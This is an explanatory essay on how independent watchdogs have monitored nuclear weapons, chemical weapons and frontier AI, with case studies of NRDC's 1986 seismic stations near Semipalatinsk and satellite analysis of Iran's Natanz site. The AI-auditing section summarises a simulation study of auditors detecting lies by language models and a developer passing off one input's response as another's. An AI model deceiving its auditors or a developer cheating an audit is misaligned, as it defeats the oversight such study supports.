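# How independent watchdogs have affected nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and frontier AI from outside

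## What an independent watchdog is and how its effect can be judged

An independent watchdog is a group that gathers and publishes evidence about a dangerous technology and belongs to neither the government nor the organisation it watches. Such private groups have monitored nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and, more recently, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. They are at a disadvantage because the people who know most about a warhead or an unreleased model are those who made it. Watchdogs have still sometimes changed the course of these technologies, despite how little they can usually see.

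*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI company can use everything it knows to assess its own model but has a conflict of interest, while an outside assessor is free of that conflict but often cannot see enough to judge the risk. The problem is worse in weapons programmes, where the law usually requires secrecy. A watchdog needs both access and credibility, but gaining more of one can reduce the other. For example, a group that depends on its host's goodwill for entry has a reason to soften its criticism.

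Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models or substantially extend what an existing one can do. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model does not qualify.

### Inspectorates, whistleblowers, journalists and campaigners

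The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an official inspectorate, though the press often calls it a watchdog. Governments founded it in 1957 and run it through a board of 35 nations. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency* lists the agency's functions as including promoting peaceful atomic energy and applying safeguards, the checks meant to show that nuclear material stays out of weapons. By its own count, the IAEA made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

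The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspecting chemical plants and the destruction of stockpiles. The convention also lets a member demand a "challenge" inspection of another member it suspects of breaking it. No state had ever done so, according to a 2010 survey of the field by Ola Dahlman, who had led technical work on verifying the nuclear test ban. His survey appeared in *Arms control verification*, a collection from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

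*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea that private citizens might help with such work to a 1946 essay by the scientist and activist Leo Szilard. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist from the wartime Manhattan Project, revived the idea in 1992 under the name "societal verification". Verification means checking whether a party keeps a stated commitment, such as a treaty. Iraq's undeclared nuclear work had recently come to light after years in which routine inspections mostly did not cover it, and Rotblat doubted that better instruments alone would solve the problem. He thought treaties should therefore give citizens a duty to report their own state's violations and a right to do so safely.

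Rotblat thought that insiders at the plants might notice odd recruitment or purchasing, and that outsiders could watch construction, transport and the effects on the land around a site. A watchdog is one of these outsiders, though it may depend heavily on a whistleblower, an insider who reports. Neither has gained the legal standing that Rotblat wanted. Advocates proposed a "Rotblat clause" during the negotiation of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, but the negotiating states did not agree to it.

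Journalists are harder to tell apart from watchdogs. Al-Sayed and colleagues note that non-governmental analysts, like reporters and academics, aim to be objective and usually show their evidence and method. In practice, the difference is mostly that watchdogs stay with a subject longer than newspapers do, and may count the same country's warheads every year for decades. A campaign group, by contrast, collects evidence to achieve a particular outcome.

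Real organisations mix these roles. The Natural Resources Defense Council, for example, is an American environmental campaign group that also published reference volumes on the superpowers' nuclear forces in the 1980s. Andreas Persbo, then head of the British verification group VERTIC, thought the mixing mattered. In the same UNIDIR collection, he distinguished monitoring, which records something over time, from verification, which ends in a judgement about whether a state is telling the truth. When VERTIC interviewed a dozen non-governmental organisations in 2006, all of them thought that groups like theirs could usefully monitor compliance, but only half thought that they could help to judge it. Few would have fully trusted another group's judgement.

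Persbo attributed this more to motive than to competence, since anyone can attack the conclusions of an assessor who has a cause to advance. Even official bodies face this objection. Critics have discounted the IAEA's investigation of the 1986 Chernobyl accident on the grounds that the agency promotes nuclear power. But having a cause does not by itself discredit a group. Persbo conceded that few people fault the methods of Human Rights Watch or Amnesty International, although both campaign. A group seems able to offset much of the suspicion of bias by using methods that hostile readers can check.

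### Four sources of outside knowledge

A group without access to a site can still learn about it from signals that can be detected outside. An underground explosion shakes the ground, a running reactor gives off heat, and a satellite can photograph a new building. The treaty banning nuclear tests has its own monitoring network. Dahlman described it in the UNIDIR collection as 321 stations in more than 90 countries that detect vibrations in the earth, oceans and air and sample for radioactive particles and gases. Private seismometers record the same seismic waves, and companies now sell satellite pictures of a kind that only governments used to have.

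Photographs can be especially misleading. Al-Sayed and colleagues observe that many people see a photograph as proof but a written argument as open to dispute. Yet a photograph shows only the place an analyst chose to look at. Most of the analysts live in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to look at countries that already worry the governments there. The scholars Rothe and Shim call this the "selective gaze". A long list of exposed sites in one country and none in another may therefore reflect the analysts' choices as much as any real difference between the countries.

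A second source is physical samples of soil, water, plant material or a victim's blood. Chemical analysis can sometimes identify a poison beyond reasonable doubt, which satellite images cannot do. But someone has to reach the site in time, because soil and water samples degrade, as an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted of Syria. The OPCW has no network of monitoring stations to rely on instead. Frontier AI has no close equivalent to a soil sample.

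Watchdogs also use public records: budgets, building permits, export papers, scientific articles, court filings, treaty declarations and, increasingly, videos that bystanders post online. Analysts call conclusions drawn from material that anyone can obtain open-source intelligence, a label that also covers commercial satellite pictures and has nothing to do with open-source software. *Too much information, too little IAEA* (Fischer, 2026) lists the main hazards: the volume is enormous, governments and others plant false material, and analysts who want to publish first may make mistakes. Records also support some conclusions much better than others. In his account of treaty declarations, Dahlman explains that inspectors can fairly easily confirm that a declared site holds what the declaration lists, but have far more trouble showing that nothing exists anywhere else. The same is true for outsiders,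 who have less information than inspectors do.

The last source, tests of a released product, belongs almost entirely to AI, because anyone with an account can question a commercial model but nobody can buy a warhead to test. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments of AI rest on public information and public products, and they consider these assessments valuable but insufficient. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give some of the reasons they fall short. The safeguards on a released model can hide what it would do without them, and limits on the number of queries may leave a tester with too few answers for sound statistics. The public is also already using the model, so a warning comes late.

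*Disarmament and Non-proliferation Verification*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, gives two reasons why an official inspectorate might want outside help despite these limits. It argues that outsiders can try new techniques without waiting for a treaty to authorise them, and that having a second group examine the evidence gives more chances to confirm or refute a first finding.

### From no access to access by right

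A watchdog has insider access if it can reach the sites, staff, documents or unreleased systems of the organisation it monitors. Without that access, it relies on signals, samples and records that get out of the organisation. In AI, the next level of access lets a watchdog test the product on the same terms as any customer, but it still can't directly observe what happens inside the company.

Invited access is the next step, in which the watched party chooses to let outsiders in and can stop doing so. In 2009 France invited non-governmental observers to Marcoule and Pierrelatte, where it had once made material for its nuclear weapons. They saw the former uranium enrichment plant, a plutonium reactor being dismantled and the old military reprocessing plant. In a working paper then submitted to a treaty meeting and quoted in the UNIDIR collection, France said the visitors had been able to see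 that the French closure was "a concrete and effective reality". The visit was unprecedented and probably informative. It also let France cite outside observers in its support, though France had chosen the sites they saw.

AI companies grant invited access by contract. The terms rarely become public, as Brundage and colleagues report, and the company can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. The depth varies as well. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to an unreleased model:

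- With black-box access, evaluators put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes together with its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for instance the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.
- White-box access opens the whole system, including its internal activity, and lets evaluators train the model further to see what it can be made to do.

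They are right to treat information about the model and time to work on it separately, because full access for four days may be worth less than partial access for a month. The periods they found or considered range from less than a week before release to more than 20 working days.

The value of deeper access to a model can depend on the auditor's task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors as small neural networks and varied how much access each had to the audited model's internals, how many queries it could make and how large it was. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than extra access. When it was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access was decisive. In the third task,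 detecting lies by four large language models, the first hidden layer that the auditor could read made the crucial difference and deeper layers added little. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were not in the auditor's training data.

These auditors learned from examples with known answers, which real investigators seldom have, so the effects may be larger or smaller in practice. It is still believable that access matters most when the watched party may be cheating. However, an organisation that cheats has the least reason to grant that access.

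A legal right of access ought to solve that problem. Inspectorates have this right and watchdogs almost never do, but a state can still refuse to honour it. Iran's safeguards agreement obliges it to report on its nuclear material and admit inspectors, but the IAEA's head told the agency's board in March 2026 that Iran had provided neither reports nor access for the sites attacked in June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). This had not changed by November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had taken place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The legal right still makes a refusal a breach, which other states can raise in a formal meeting, whereas a private group that Iran turned away would have no legal grounds for complaint.

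### Judging what a watchdog achieved

Four questions apply to any case: what could the group see, who paid for the work, why did anyone believe it, and what changed?

Funding affects both the quality of a watchdog's work and how much people trust it. The groups that VERTIC interviewed complained that volunteers were unevenly trained and that funders preferred setting up a monitoring system to keeping it running. Government funding can make the work steadier, but it may also make the watchdog look less independent. In AI, the same concern arises when the company under review pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund auditors.

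The UN General Assembly endorsed a demanding standard of proof in 1988, when it asked that verification provide "clear and convincing evidence" in good time. Persbo took "evidence" to mean that governments often want the raw material, or at least a chain of circumstantial facts they can follow for themselves, rather than an analyst's summary.

Effects run from weak to strong, roughly in this order:

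1. The press covers the finding.
2. A government or company replies officially.
3. Someone with better access inspects the site, or an authority corrects its claim.
4. A legislature passes a law, or states agree on a treaty.
5. The watched party changes what it does.

Many findings get no further than the second grade. Most of VERTIC's interviewees said that states took an interest in their findings and commented on them, but few could say that a government always took the results into account. Persbo wrote that "after that little seems to happen." The order of the grades is not strict, since a quiet change at one factory is worth more than a treaty that nobody obeys. When outsiders find that an accusation was false, as with the scientists who disputed the American "yellow rain" charge of the 1980s, a correction may be all that anyone could ask for.

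None of these grades measures whether the group was right, since a mistaken claim can make headlines and even set off an inspection. Judging accuracy requires a separate check against later, firmer evidence, such as an inspection, a declassified figure or a confession.

Showing that a watchdog caused a change is harder. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, say a group has influence only when it intentionally passes on information that alters negotiators' behaviour. A group can be active and well connected without changing anything, and Andresen and Gulbrandsen, who study environmental groups and climate policy, warn that authors have often confused influence with a group's access, activities or resources.

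If a watchdog publishes pictures of a hidden plant and inspectors arrive three months later, the pictures may not be the reason. The government that pressed for the inspection may have had sharper pictures for a year, and a defector, a change of president or a trade dispute may have prompted it to act. The publication could still have mattered, because officials often cannot discuss secret intelligence in public but can cite a published report. That is a smaller claim than saying the watchdog discovered the plant, and it needs its own evidence.

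Greenspan names two methods for judging a watchdog's effect in a student's note on this literature, written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Process tracing puts the evidence in sequence to see whether the group's finding reached the people who acted. Counterfactual analysis estimates what would probably have happened without the group. Both rely on witnesses with an interest in the answer, since watchdogs use their successes to raise money and governments dislike admitting that outsiders influenced them.

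Neither method can detect deterrence. A monitoring system can deter cheating even where it would probably miss it, because anyone considering cheating cannot be sure of going undetected. General Shalikashvili made this argument about the test-ban treaty in a report to the American president, which Dahlman quotes in the UNIDIR collection. If private watchdogs deter anyone in the same way, the tests or shipments they prevent leave no record to trace.

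## Seismic stations beside the Soviet nuclear test site, 1986

In July 1986 American seismologists set up instruments around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that was also compiling lists of the superpowers' weapons and tests. In an early case of invited access, the Soviets let them in to show that testing had stopped. Several of the Americans involved have since credited the project with helping to bring about a test ban.

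### A moratorium in need of a witness

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused because it wanted to develop new weapons. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) recall in *Citizen Scientist* that US officials played down the halt, suggesting that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and needed no more for the moment, and that they might be cheating with small explosions in Kazakhstan.

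An earlier attempt to ban all nuclear tests had failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspections. In 1962 President Kennedy insisted on at least five or six inspections a year of suspicious tremors on Soviet soil, but Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. The treaty they concluded in 1963 therefore did not ban underground tests.

In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev and was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, met the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen. Velikhov suggested that the Soviet Union might invite "a credible third party" to confirm that it was not testing. Von Hippel found three candidates, whose representatives travelled to Moscow for a workshop in May 1986.

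Two of the three possible monitors could not take part. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an association of legislators from many countries, could monitor a moratorium only if the United States joined it. Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, had his own plan, but the administration would not let a federal agency participate. That left NRDC, which did not need any government's backing.

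NRDC's physicist Thomas Cochran had got the idea while trying to count secret American tests. He realised that seismometers outside the Nevada Test Site could detect the small ones, he said in Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026). He doubted that anyone would fund a project that monitored only the United States, and a colleague proposed monitoring both countries. The final plan drew on all three candidates. According to von Hippel's article *Arms Control Physics* (1989), Evernden's work supplied the network's design, and the parliamentarians had already recruited its scientific director, Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado. NRDC raised the money and ran the project.

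Velikhov and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed the agreement on 28 May 1986. It provided for three stations around each country's main test site. Von Hippel and Kurokawa say NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations. Cochran remembers leaving a single meeting in New York with half a million dollars from each of three funders. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first-year cost of the project, then the largest the group had undertaken, at $2.4 million.

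The team landed in Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment and learned it had no permission to travel to the area around the test site. Cochran and a Soviet academician negotiated a memorandum stating that "the recording of the tests of nuclear weapons is not necessary" to the research. This satisfied Soviet officials, and the seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July. The concession was considerable for a project meant to verify a halt in testing. The stations could confirm the moratorium while it lasted, but the Americans had no guarantee that they could record a test if it ended.

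Velikhov had not obtained full approval either. He later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, strongly opposed letting foreigners in, and that Gorbachev then suggested dropping the project. Velikhov said he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Velikhov is the only source for this story, but other accounts also describe resistance. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in a Russian-language history of the project, report that the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests.

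The Soviet hosts kept the Americans off the test site, but gave them maps and geological data and let them choose locations nearby. The three stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, formed a triangle 200 to 300 kilometres from the site. The team began with portable instruments on the surface. In 1987 it replaced them with more sensitive ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there is much less background noise.

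### Telling a small test from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake blocks of rock slide past each other. Both produce P waves, compressions that travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air and usually reach a station first. An earthquake tends to produce stronger waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion with equally strong P waves. Seismologists compare the strength of the P waves and surface waves to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also estimate the depth of the source, since many earthquakes start far below any hole a government could drill for a bomb.

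The third clue is frequency. More of an explosion's energy goes into rapid vibrations, and this answers one of the scenarios that opponents of a test ban put forward, in which the Soviets would wait for a large earthquake and set off a bomb while the ground was still shaking. Something like this had happened on 14 September 1979, when an array of seismometers in Norway recorded an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands and, about a minute later, a signal from Kazakhstan. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, reproduce the record in two versions:

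- Between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations per second, the earthquake dominates the record and hides the other event.
- Between 3.2 and 5.2 vibrations per second, the earthquake has mostly faded and a sharp spike stands out. It came from a nuclear test of about half a kiloton, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

Von Hippel showed this record to Gorbachev in Moscow in July 1986.

High-frequency seismic waves weaken faster with distance than low-frequency ones, which is a reason to put stations close to a test site. NRDC's team chose seismometers that could record these high frequencies. To test the network's sensitivity, the American and Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons in each country. Amramina and Pilipenko report that three stations at this distance could reliably detect explosions as small as about 10 tons, locate them and estimate their size.

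A state might also muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern. American opponents of a ban claimed that this could weaken the signal by a factor of 300. In the experiments that Amramina and Pilipenko describe, the effect was much smaller. A US test in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 weakened the signal by a factor of about 60 at one to two vibrations per second, and by less at higher frequencies. A Soviet test of about 8 kilotons in 1976 weakened it by a factor of about 30. Muffling could therefore still help hide a test, but it was less useful against instruments that recorded high frequencies.

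### From magnitude to yield

Detecting a test is easier than measuring its yield, the energy it releases. Yield mattered because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not ratified the treaty, but the US and Soviet governments both said they were observing it. From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

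Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists estimate yield. They first calculate a magnitude from the P wave:

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the size of the largest swing in the ground in the first few seconds, *T* is the time that one vibration takes, and *C* corrects for the distance to the station. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the swing adds 0.3 to the magnitude. After averaging the results from many stations, seismologists convert magnitude into yield with a second formula, in which *q* is the yield in kilotons:

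*m* = *a* + *b* log *q*

The constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield, and they depend on the rock. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a passing wave. The mantle beneath Kazakhstan absorbs less, so a bomb of the same yield produces a larger signal there. Without a correction, the Nevada formula overestimates the yield of Soviet tests. American officials had reason to know this from 1965. That year they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

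The government classified its own constants, but Evernden and Marsh (1987) pointed out that it had released enough Nevada yields for others to work out the relation between magnitude and yield. For the Soviet site, seismologists later published *m* = 4.48 + 0.79 log *q*, where *m* is the magnitude and *q* is the yield in kilotons. A test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would then have a magnitude of about 6.2. Amramina and Pilipenko report that signals from Kazakhstan were more than twice as large as those from equal explosions in Nevada. If they were exactly twice as large and the slope was the same, the relation for Nevada would be roughly *m* = 4.18 + 0.79 log *q*. Under that formula, a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to about 360 kilotons, so using it for the Soviet site would make a legal test look like a gross violation.

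The US Air Force's monitoring centre made this kind of error in 1976, when it began reporting Soviet yields well above the limit. In 1977 its scientific panel unanimously accepted that the figures needed a correction. But to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. In the example above, a 150-kiloton test would still be estimated at about 230 kilotons after half the correction. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the later accusations.

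Officials also misdescribed the remaining uncertainty. In the 1970s seismologists considered their yield estimates accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. This was possible, but van der Vink and Paine put the chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring 150 or less below 1 in 40. A government planning to cheat could not count on such a low reading, especially as the error was just as likely to make its test look larger.

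Stations inside the Soviet Union could reduce the uncertainty, because they record other kinds of wave well enough to give separate estimates. If *Z* independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of *K*, their combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*. For example, three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

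Paine was not a neutral observer, since he had gone to the Moscow workshop as a congressional aide and later worked for NRDC. However, Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion about the accusations in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), finding that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with compliance. By 1990 the administration had softened its wording to say that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

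NRDC's stations deserve only some of the credit for this. Seismologists who had taken part told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists in both countries already knew most of the results, including the difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan. The project made that knowledge public and harder for politicians to ignore. That is still useful work for a watchdog, especially when a government can pick an expert who supports its policy.

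### Opposition in Washington and a vote in the House

The US government was divided. Before the workshop, DeWind and Cochran had briefed the State Department, whose deputy secretary sent a letter neither endorsing nor opposing the trip. NRDC reported "quiet encouragement" from within the executive branch. The main opponent was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine recalls Perle asking angrily, during a break in a hearing, whether American scientists were running around the Soviet Union without his knowledge.

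The administration had more control over the return visit. When Soviet seismologists came in November 1986 to choose station sites near the Nevada Test Site, it would let them visit the area only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method of measuring a bomb's yield. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The Soviets refused the condition and had to choose the sites from documents. The Nevada stations did not begin working until 1988.

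CORRTEX cannot catch a secret test, however accurate it may have been, because the testing country has to let someone install the cable beforehand. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that time "wasted" on such techniques would make it easier to hold off a complete ban. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, quoted this to the Senate as strong evidence that the administration had been stalling. CORRTEX also did not clearly outperform seismology. At a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, it reportedly measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismologists measured it from afar at 140.

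On 8 August 1986, a month after the team reached Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests, those under one kiloton. The cutoff applied only if the Soviets also held back. According to NRDC, it was the first binding moratorium on testing the House had adopted. House and Senate negotiators dropped it that autumn, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland.

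### Did the stations help to end nuclear testing?

The House vote is the effect with the best evidence. Paine, who helped write the measure, set up a display about the stations in the lobby that members passed through on their way to vote, and one of the first seismograms appeared in the chamber. NRDC's report from that November, written before the outcome was known, says the project impressed influential moderates such as Les Aspin. The finding plainly reached the people who acted on it, but it is harder to know whether it changed enough votes to decide the result, since these witnesses all worked for the measure or the project. The House had also passed a nuclear freeze resolution a few years earlier, and the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had just made nuclear dangers vivid.

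The project failed in its more immediate aim. Reagan never joined the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Paine then tried for two years to get a one-kiloton limit through the Senate and failed. He says congressional pressure did force Reagan to accept negotiations in stages, beginning with the joint experiments of 1988. He regards those experiments as an attempt to take the subject away from private scientists.

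The stations' less dramatic but longer-lasting effect was a wider network, which a consortium of American universities negotiated with the Soviet Academy in 1988, after the Soviets had shown that they would accept foreign seismic stations. US government money replaced NRDC's. By 1990 four stations were working, and Cochran told the Senate that running the network for a year cost a fraction of one CORRTEX measurement in the Soviet Union. Access of this kind beside a weapons test site was new, although seismologists from the two countries had met before. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel, 2025) describes a 1982 meeting in Moscow under an official environmental agreement.

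In autumn 1992 Congress passed, and President George H. W. Bush signed, a law that suspended American nuclear tests for nine months, allowed at most 15 more after that, and banned testing from late 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the pause in 1993, and states concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty has not entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Von Hippel and colleagues say that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has nonetheless complied with the treaty's ban on testing since 1998.

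They present the stations as part of the path to that law, but much else happened in the six years between. Two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in February 1989 and set off a mass protest movement in Kazakhstan. The last test there took place that October, and the republic closed the site in 1991. Truthdig's *The De Facto Nuclear Test Ban Is Under Threat* credits these activists with the Soviet halt that prompted the American one. Lewis, in *U.S.-Russia Test Site Transparency Measures*, stresses Gorbachev's second moratorium, of October 1991. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and France stopped testing in April 1992. With the rival gone, Congress would probably have reconsidered testing even without the stations. The stations probably weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban, which made it easier for legislators to act when they had other reasons to. Showing that the stations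 did more than this would require evidence from the senators who changed their minds between 1988 and 1992.

Historians have found more influence in Moscow. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) concludes that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in changing Soviet security policy in the 1980s. Nuclear testing is one of the two issues he examines. He also finds that after 1989 such advocates became freer to promote their ideas but less effective at getting them adopted. The story of the stations fits his account, because in a centralised state one adviser with access to the leader could get foreigners into Kazakhstan over the military's objections. NRDC's influence in Moscow depended heavily on Velikhov and would have been difficult to repeat without him.

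### A host that wanted to be believed

The project was a risk for Gorbachev, but Amramina and Pilipenko, following the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, write that it gave him a chance to show Washington that the new Soviet leadership was serious about arms control. Washington had little trust in the Soviet government's statements, so American scientists with their own instruments were more convincing, provided that the Soviets really had stopped testing.

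Velikhov used the same approach in 1987, when he took NRDC staff, three members of Congress and two journalists to a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, and the US government had correctly said that this one broke the rule. The Pentagon also suspected that it was meant to direct a battle against incoming missiles. The visitors measured the spacing of its receivers and worked out that its wavelength was too long for this. They also saw that the building was not hardened against nearby nuclear explosions. Paine, who went along, thought it "a hunk of junk", and briefed CIA analysts who had only seen it from above. The visit weakened the Pentagon's more alarming suspicion and drew attention to the treaty violation. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation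 and the government began to tear the radar down.

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let American scientists measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. US negotiators had refused to limit cruise missiles at sea, arguing that inspectors could not tell nuclear ones from conventional ones without intruding too far. A neutron detector on a Soviet helicopter picked up the warhead from as far as 70 metres away. This showed that detection was possible at close range, but it also refuted a claim someone at the Soviet Academy had made to Velikhov that an instrument could find warheads from a mile away. Cochran told Columbia University that he had already known such detectors could not verify limits on warheads at sea, and that he used the dispute as an opportunity to do the experiments.

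In each case Velikhov chose the site and could have cancelled the visit, much as AI companies can with the evaluators they invite. An invitation is better evidence when the visitors bring instruments that could reveal something embarrassing to the host. The seismologists' instruments would probably have recorded a Soviet test of even a few dozen tons during the moratorium.

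## Satellite pictures of suspected nuclear sites in Iran and Iraq

The seismologists in Kazakhstan had needed Velikhov to get them in. By about 2000, companies had begun to sell satellite pictures sharp enough to show single buildings, so a private group could look at a closed site without its owner's permission. In the best-known case, in December 2002, the Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute), a Washington group under David Albright, published a picture of a large construction site at Natanz in central Iran and judged that Iran was probably building a uranium enrichment plant there. The Institute was right, but it had started from a tip, and the US government and the IAEA already knew about the site.

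### How analysts read a picture from orbit

Agents in the United States and Russia began selling pictures from spy satellites in the early 1990s, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*. In 1995 the US government also released old photographs from its Corona spy satellites. John Pike's Public Eye programme at the Federation of American Scientists used both kinds to inform public debate about the world's arsenals. An American company launched the Ikonos satellite in 1999. It could photograph a site to order, and each pixel covered about a metre of ground.

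When Jeffrey Lewis described the field for NTI in *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, each pixel in the best pictures on sale covered a patch of ground 35 centimetres wide, about the size of a hubcap. At that resolution, a car is about 13 pixels long and 5 wide. At one metre per pixel, it is roughly 5 by 2, so an analyst can tell that something is parked there but not much more.

Sharper pictures do not help much once a building is underground, but large underground plants usually begin as an open hole. Lewis explains that builders construct the plant inside the hole and then cover it with earth, a method called cut-and-cover. An analyst with a picture from before the roof goes on can measure the halls and see how thick the walls are, though a year later the site may look like a field.

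A buried plant still needs power and air, so analysts look for an electrical substation and ventilation structures. A reactor also needs water. Fences and protected entrances suggest how much the owner fears intruders or bombs. An ordinary military bunker may have all of these features, so analysts look for a combination that few other buildings would share and compare the site with plants whose purpose they know.

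Analysts also use imaging companies' archives to check for digging in the years when a secret plant was supposedly built. They have since applied these methods to China's missile silos and to AI data centres.

### The tip about Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told the press about secret sites near Natanz and Arak. It said Natanz would house a fuel fabrication plant, which turns uranium into fuel for reactors. An enrichment plant is more worrying because it can produce material for bombs as well as for power stations. It does this by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction.

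The group gave only a rough location, but the Institute used it to find the site in a picture taken on 16 September, in the archive of the imaging company DigitalGlobe. Albright and Hinderstein (2002) published their interpretation on 12 December in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*. They considered fuel fabrication unlikely and thought, from the nature of the buildings, that the site was possibly an enrichment plant. If so, they thought it most likely used gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. They also concluded that Iran was building a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which one type of reactor uses.

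The Institute's statement cites "confidential sources" as well as the pictures. It also mentions a senior Iranian official who had told the Institute a few years earlier that Iran wanted to be able to carry out every stage of making nuclear fuel. The Institute therefore had some information from insiders, although nobody from the Institute had been to Natanz.

By March 2003 the Institute had a second picture, from 7 February. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, compared the two:

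- Two underground halls each measured about 190 by 170 metres. The September picture showed their very thick walls. By February workers were building the roofs, with cranes, cement trucks and a large number of pipes on the site.
- A road that led down into the excavation in September was largely underground by February. The shape of the entrance tunnel seemed to protect the plant from a direct hit.
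- Above ground, six buildings stood inside a high-security fence. They had no skylights or roof exhausts, and each pair had its own air-conditioning.

They estimated the plant's capacity from its floor area. The two halls covered a little over 60,000 square metres. Allowing roughly one square metre per machine, they made a "crude" estimate of about 50,000 centrifuges. Enrichment capacity is measured in separative work units (SWU), and they assumed that each machine could perform up to 5 SWU a year, or up to 250,000 SWU for the whole plant. Iran's announced plans for 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power would need about 600,000 SWU a year, while making three nuclear weapons a year would need only about 10,000.

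The plant was therefore far larger than a weapons programme required, which supported Iran's claim that it wanted fuel for power stations. But Iran could have used 4 percent of the capacity to make three bombs a year, or built a second, much smaller plant elsewhere. The pictures could not show what Iran intended.

Albright and Hinderstein's estimate matched what Iran told the IAEA, that the plant would hold more than 50,000 centrifuges, but it may not have been independent. Iran gave the IAEA its figure in February, three weeks before they published, and they were already using details from the IAEA's visit, such as the 160 or so centrifuges in a pilot plant. The judgement they published in December is a fairer test, because no inspector had yet been inside.

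### What inspectors found and what officials already knew

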